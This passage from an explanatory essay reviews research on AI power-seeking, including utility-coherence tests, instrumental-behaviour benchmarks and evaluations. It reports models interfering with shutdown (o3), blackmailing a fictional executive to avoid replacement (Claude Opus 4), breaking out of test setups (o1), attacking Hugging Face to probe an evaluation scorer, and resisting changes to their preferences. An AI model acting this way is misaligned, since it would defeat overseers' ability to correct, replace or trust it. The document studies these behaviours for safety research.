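Soares made the condition more concrete in a 2023 essay, arguing that AI systems' weakness at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and their apparent lack of wants are more or less the same fact. He therefore expected them to disappear together. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky argue that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to behave as though it wants to succeed. One of their examples is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. During a security test, a server that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started the server itself, and retrieved the secret text from it.

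Soares's condition avoids the vagueness of "sufficiently advanced" because we can measure the length of the tasks a system completes without first asking whether it seeks power. But by "wanting" he means steadily steering round obstacles towards a result, and nobody can finish a long engineering project without doing that. The link between completing long tasks and wanting is therefore partly true by definition. It doesn't show that a system which persists with the user's task will also pursue its own ends after the task is over.

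Other defenders also reply that the classical arguments aren't about present systems. A commenter on *Another Argument Against Maximizer-Centric Alignment* added that AI companies regard the difference between present systems and the ones in those arguments as a failure and are doing their best to fix it. If so, we should expect their systems to reach the capability threshold eventually, but we can't tell from this how near it is.

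By 2026 at least one defender was citing current systems as evidence for the argument. That August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. In a comment under Shah's old post, the defender argued that reinforcement learning, when it scores later outcomes, penalises strategies that go in circles, and would therefore remove the kind of preference for particular histories that Shah had used to rationalise twitching. The defender said this was why the agents' attack succeeded.

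Another commenter replied that we need first a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes, and then an argument that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power. Training on outcomes could well be that reason, and the commenter thought developers were already training AI systems this way. But Shah's point had only been that somebody must supply the first part. Even pessimists disagree about that part. *Foom & Doom 2*, whose author expects alignment to be very hard, names consequentialist preferences as one of three sources of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who is even more pessimistic.

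If a system gets its goals from training on outcomes, the threshold depends more on how developers train the system than on its ability. A less capable model trained at length to complete tasks could be above the threshold, while a far more knowledgeable one trained only to predict text could be below it. Developers know how they train their models, so they could check this condition directly. They would still have to find out how far into the future the resulting goals extend, and training scores aren't enough to determine that.

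## Tests on language models

Researchers have tested the assumptions and predictions of power-seeking arguments on language models. They test the assumptions by checking whether a model's choices fit a single utility function and whether its errors follow a pattern. They test the predictions by putting a model in a situation where avoiding shutdown or deceiving people would help with its task, and recording how it responds.

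### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Much of the work on preferences responds to *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They then swapped the order of the options and used the answers to estimate how likely the model was to pick one outcome over the other.

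They then looked for utilities that would reproduce these probabilities. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if its value to the model varied a little each time the question came up:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, so outcomes with equal averages get 50% each. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. When utilities fitted to some of the choices also predict the others, the choices resemble those of an agent with one ranking of outcomes. These predictions became more accurate as the language models became more capable.

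Mazeika and colleagues define coherent preferences as complete and transitive. To test transitivity, they drew outcomes three at a time and looked for cycles in the models' preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. On this measure, more capable models are more consistent, as the coherence argument predicts.

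The evidence for completeness is weaker. The tests treat a model as closer to complete when it answers more decisively and keeps its answer when the wording or order changes. But a model that may only answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap, and a good statistical fit doesn't rule out such a gap.

Thornley's egg and album example shows why. Suppose an agent always prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg, but picks the album 50% of the time when choosing between it and either of the others. Give the egg an average utility of 0, the egg plus a dollar 0.5, and the album 0, with variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 100. The formula then predicts that the agent picks the egg plus a dollar over the egg 99.98% of the time, but over the album only 52% of the time. The fit is nearly perfect, and it represents the agent's preferential gap as high uncertainty about the album's value.

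Mazeika and colleagues also tested some of the requirements that expected utility adds to a simple ranking of outcomes. They compared a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of its utilities for the possible results. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an upcoming election. In 20 small scenarios, more capable models came closer to valuing a situation by the outcomes it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, which suggests that models were treating some situations as means to an end.

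Their results on time fit the idealised agent less well. They gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and larger models' answers fitted that curve better and an exponential one worse. The theorems about MDPs use exponential discounting, where each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so the agent's plans stay the same as time passes.

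A hyperbolic discounter might value a sum n months away at 1/(1 + n) of its face value. It would take $1,000 now over $1,500 next month, because it values the later sum at only $750. It would also take $1,500 in 13 months over $1,000 in 12 months, because it values these at about $107 and $77. If it still discounted the same way a year later, it would want to switch to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it for the change. Nobody observed the models reversing a plan like this, but the larger ones were moving away from exponential discounting, which prevents such reversals.

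### When models may decline to choose

A widely repeated finding from *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries as *Utility Engineering*, using two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

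This finding shows that the format of the question can produce a ranking that the model wouldn't otherwise report. It doesn't show that the forced choices meant nothing. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves. Developers may also have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

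"No preference" could mean either indifference or a preferential gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer either "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some models, including Qwen-3-8B, mostly chose "depends", which sounds like a gap but might only mean that the question left something out. Thornley's dollar test, which improves one option slightly and checks whether the model now chooses it, could help distinguish indifference from a gap.

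Other researchers use "completeness" to mean something easier to satisfy. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures it by how likely a model is to pick one of the options on the menu. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers more of the axioms, with separate tests for transitivity, continuity, and independence (whether adding the same lottery to both sides reverses a preference). But its completeness test asks each question in both orders and looks for a definite comparison. A model can pass because it has a full ranking or because it always answers the question.

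### Better versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, since it presumably prefers the improved A to A.

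They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI model write three better and three worse versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and by another model, they kept 100 ladders. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given ladder and outside statement if its probability of choosing the ladder's statement never falls as that statement improves.

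Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The lowest was 10.1%, for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
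| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The medium-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with capability and that reasoning matters more than size. But reasoning had a large effect only in the GPT-5.4 models, and its effect was negative for GLM-4.5. Ajayi and colleagues also warn that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones.

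The test is strict, because one dip anywhere fails the whole ladder. With six steps between seven versions, an 8% chance of a dip at each step lowers the pass rate to about 61%. Most of the models' choices moved in the right direction, and models choosing between two versions on the same ladder picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. These results are therefore compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. The models' choices broadly follow a ranking but often depart from it in the details.

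The test is also lenient in that it passes a model that rejects every version of a statement, since the model's chance of choosing the statement never falls. Claude Opus 4.6's choices changed little as the statements improved, and with reasoning on, it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable upward trend. Some of its high score may come from ignoring the improvements.

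### Choices that lead to work

Models in these experiments don't have to act on their answers. By contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. Some choices were between Quora-style questions, and others were between professional tasks from 44 occupations.

On the questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. On the professional tasks, some of the weaker models tended to choose whichever task appeared in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on those tasks was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models left. They prefer to count every model, since cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the worry is exploitation, because a trader who controls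 the order of the offers could profit from the bias. But part of the rise in coherence then comes from position having less influence on capable models, which is little evidence about whether they have goals.

The preferences had little to do with power. Models avoided long versions of tedious tasks and chose questions that invited abstract reflection. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like, a feature that alone would cut the chance of choosing a question from 50% to about 14%. Given tools and "free time", Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical pictures, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Each session lasted at most ten turns, which is little time to pursue anything ambitious.

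For the power-seeking arguments, a model's preference matters only if it affects what the model does to bring about the preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won.

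Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the researchers added an appeal to try hard. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no cause attached.

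Disbelief in the sponsor doesn't seem to explain the results, because then the harmful causes should have made no difference either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of motives that carry over to other behaviour. But they cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. So a model's preferences can influence what it recommends without affecting how hard it works.

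An assistant also has to act on its user's preferences, which it may represent less consistently than its own. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen, they should be indifferent between keeping the mug and swapping it for the pen plus $3. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' estimates. An agent that relied on these estimates could make a poor series of trades for its user even if its own preferences contained no cycles.

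### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherent" in a different sense, which concerns a model's mistakes rather than its preferences. They ask whether a model that fails at a task tends to fail in the same way each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The error would be mostly bias in an agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal, and mostly variance in one that failed erratically. The researchers compare erratic failures to industrial accidents.

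They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance between attempts, even when they compared attempts at the same question. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, so a single run would be a poor guide to whether it would accept being switched off.

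In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic errors on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks got larger, their knowledge of where the lowest point was improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

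Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. Their measure supports this less directly than it seems to, because it also depends on how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model's code passes a programming task's only test on a fraction p of attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average squared error is then 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so variance makes up a share p of the error.

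On a single pass/fail task, a model that passes 10% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time has 0.9, so a model becomes more "incoherent" just by improving. Across many tasks, error-incoherence can differ from the pass rate, since a model that always passes some tests and never passes the others has an error-incoherence of zero.

The researchers can measure bias only on tasks that have a correct answer. They also believe their tasks had no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. They expect bias from badly specified rewards to dominate as models improve, which is the case that most worries people who predict power-seeking. Erratic behaviour also doesn't exclude a system from the theorem about retargetable decision-makers, which covers agents that choose partly at random.

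Variance is more relevant to whether a system could carry out a long plan. If each step has an independent 1% chance of sending the plan off course, and the agent never corrects itself, only about 37% of 100-step plans succeed. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance, and that larger reasoning budgets usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. So making agents better at correcting their mistakes also makes them better at carrying out long plans, whatever the plans' aims.

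### One model through reinforcement learning

If training on outcomes makes models more goal-directed, they might show more instrumental behaviour as that training goes on. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tests this on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter model. The test was possible because the developers of OLMo-3, an open family of language models, released versions from many points in its training.

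Its developers had first trained it on example answers through supervised fine-tuning. They then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks score the model's answers.

The researchers gave each version the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model only writes about what it would do. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

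| Stage of training | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Instrumental rate | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference optimisation | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
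| Reinforcement learning, step 1050 | 14 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Much of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is less certain than the later fall, because the rate had been 34.2% only 25 steps earlier and the judges agreed on barely half of the responses at the peak. Much of their high agreement at the end could be due to chance, since two judges who each flagged 12% of responses at random would agree 79% of the time.

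The fall is fairly clear. Of the 19 prompts that drew an instrumental response after supervised fine-tuning, 13 no longer did so in the final version, and only three others had started to. Alparslan and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant, although they give the p-value for one test as 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text. They also ran a preliminary test of a 32-billion-parameter version, whose rate fell from 35.53% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.37% in the final version and was higher than the smaller model's at both stages. They tested no versions in between, so nobody knows whether the larger model's rate also rose first.

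They suggest that a reward for correct maths or code gives a model little reason to seek resources or avoid shutdown, and may narrow the range of things it writes. The fall could also mean that the model is less likely to express such plans without being less inclined to carry them out. Another possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) per response. If training made the model's reasoning longer, the judges would have seen more unfinished responses, with less in them to flag.

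Some of the prompts also invite the behaviour they test for. In one, an AI system organising a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics who plan to attend, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model has to report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it and cares only about results. Alparslan and colleagues found that the framing of the prompts explained about 15% of the variation in scores and didn't account for the fall. Every version of the model was given the same prompts, so the study is better evidence about the change during training than about how often the model would do these things unprompted.

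### Shutdown and blackmail

In the best-known tests from 2025, models could take actions as well as answer questions. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt included no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt included one.

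Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the prompt was ambiguous, since it asked models both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped interfering. In a fuller study, Palisade found that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, up to 97% of the time. The rate depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was and on whether the prompt hinted at self-preservation. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

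Both sides can explain much of this. A model that tries to do what it is told will interfere with the shutdown if it reads the prompt as putting the maths first, and will stop interfering when the prompt changes the order. An agent that takes its goal from the prompt and reasons about how to achieve it would do the same, because the clearer prompt gives it a goal that includes allowing the shutdown. Scheduling the shutdown for after the last problem could distinguish both explanations from imitation. Neither an obedient model nor one whose only goal is to finish the problems would then have a reason to interfere, but a model that had picked up a habit of self-preservation from stories about AI might still do so.

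Anthropic's agentic-misalignment experiments, also from 2025, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from several other developers did so in about 80% or more. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced Claude Opus 4's rate to 37%.

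Critics objected that the scenario was contrived to make blackmail the obvious next move. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. This weakens the objection that models blackmail only because they recognise the scenario as a story, although a model's behaviour may not depend on what it writes about its situation. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research in this field more broadly for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and describing models in terms of human motives.

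The threat of replacement alone led some models to blackmail, even when the company's goals didn't conflict with the model's. This fits the instrumental explanation poorly. If a replacement would pursue the same goal equally well, an agent that cared only about the goal would have no reason to prevent the change. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would have a reason, and so would a model imitating a character who wanted to survive.

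In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face outside any fictional setting. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This knowledge is useful for almost any scored task, so seeking it is closer than blackmail to the kind of means that instrumental convergence describes.

### Behaviour without the assumptions

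None of the models in these tests is optimal, and none is fully coherent by the measures researchers have used. Their answers depend on the order of the options, and they sometimes choose an option less often after it has been improved. Some of them still interfered with a shutdown or tried blackmail. Such behaviour therefore doesn't require perfect optimality or full coherence, and falling short of these ideals doesn't show that today's systems are safe.

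These results don't show that the theorems explain what the models did. The theorem about retargetable decision-makers concerns what happens under most ways of reshuffling the rewards. A blackmail rate of 96% measures how often one trained model chose blackmail across repeated runs, which doesn't tell us what share of rewards would have produced such a model. The OLMo-3 study doesn't fill this gap, because its 16 versions differ in how much training they had rather than in their rewards.

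Researchers have seldom measured coherence and attitudes to power in the same models, but Mazeika and colleagues did. They rated how much power each of their outcomes would give an AI system and compared the ratings with the models' utilities. Preferences for non-coercive power were moderate at every level of capability. Larger models generally ranked coercive power lower, though some capable models still ranked it high. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences. Resistance to such changes is one of the five items on Bostrom's list, and on this evidence it was the one that grew with coherence. However, these results come from answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes, and developers train models to speak against coercion.

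Evidence about capability is also mixed. Cycles became rarer in more capable models, and the larger OLMo-3 model gave more instrumental responses than the smaller one, but the rate fell in both after reinforcement learning. A sentence in the prompt changed the shutdown results more than one would expect if they depended mainly on the model's capability.

A direct test of the theorem would involve training many copies of one model on different rewards, some of which favour stopping, and then giving each copy the same chance to avoid shutdown. If most copies avoided it, including those whose training had never involved shutdown, the result would fit the counting argument, and imitation and obedience wouldn't obviously explain it. If the copies' behaviour depended mainly on the wording of the prompt, the theorem would explain little of it.
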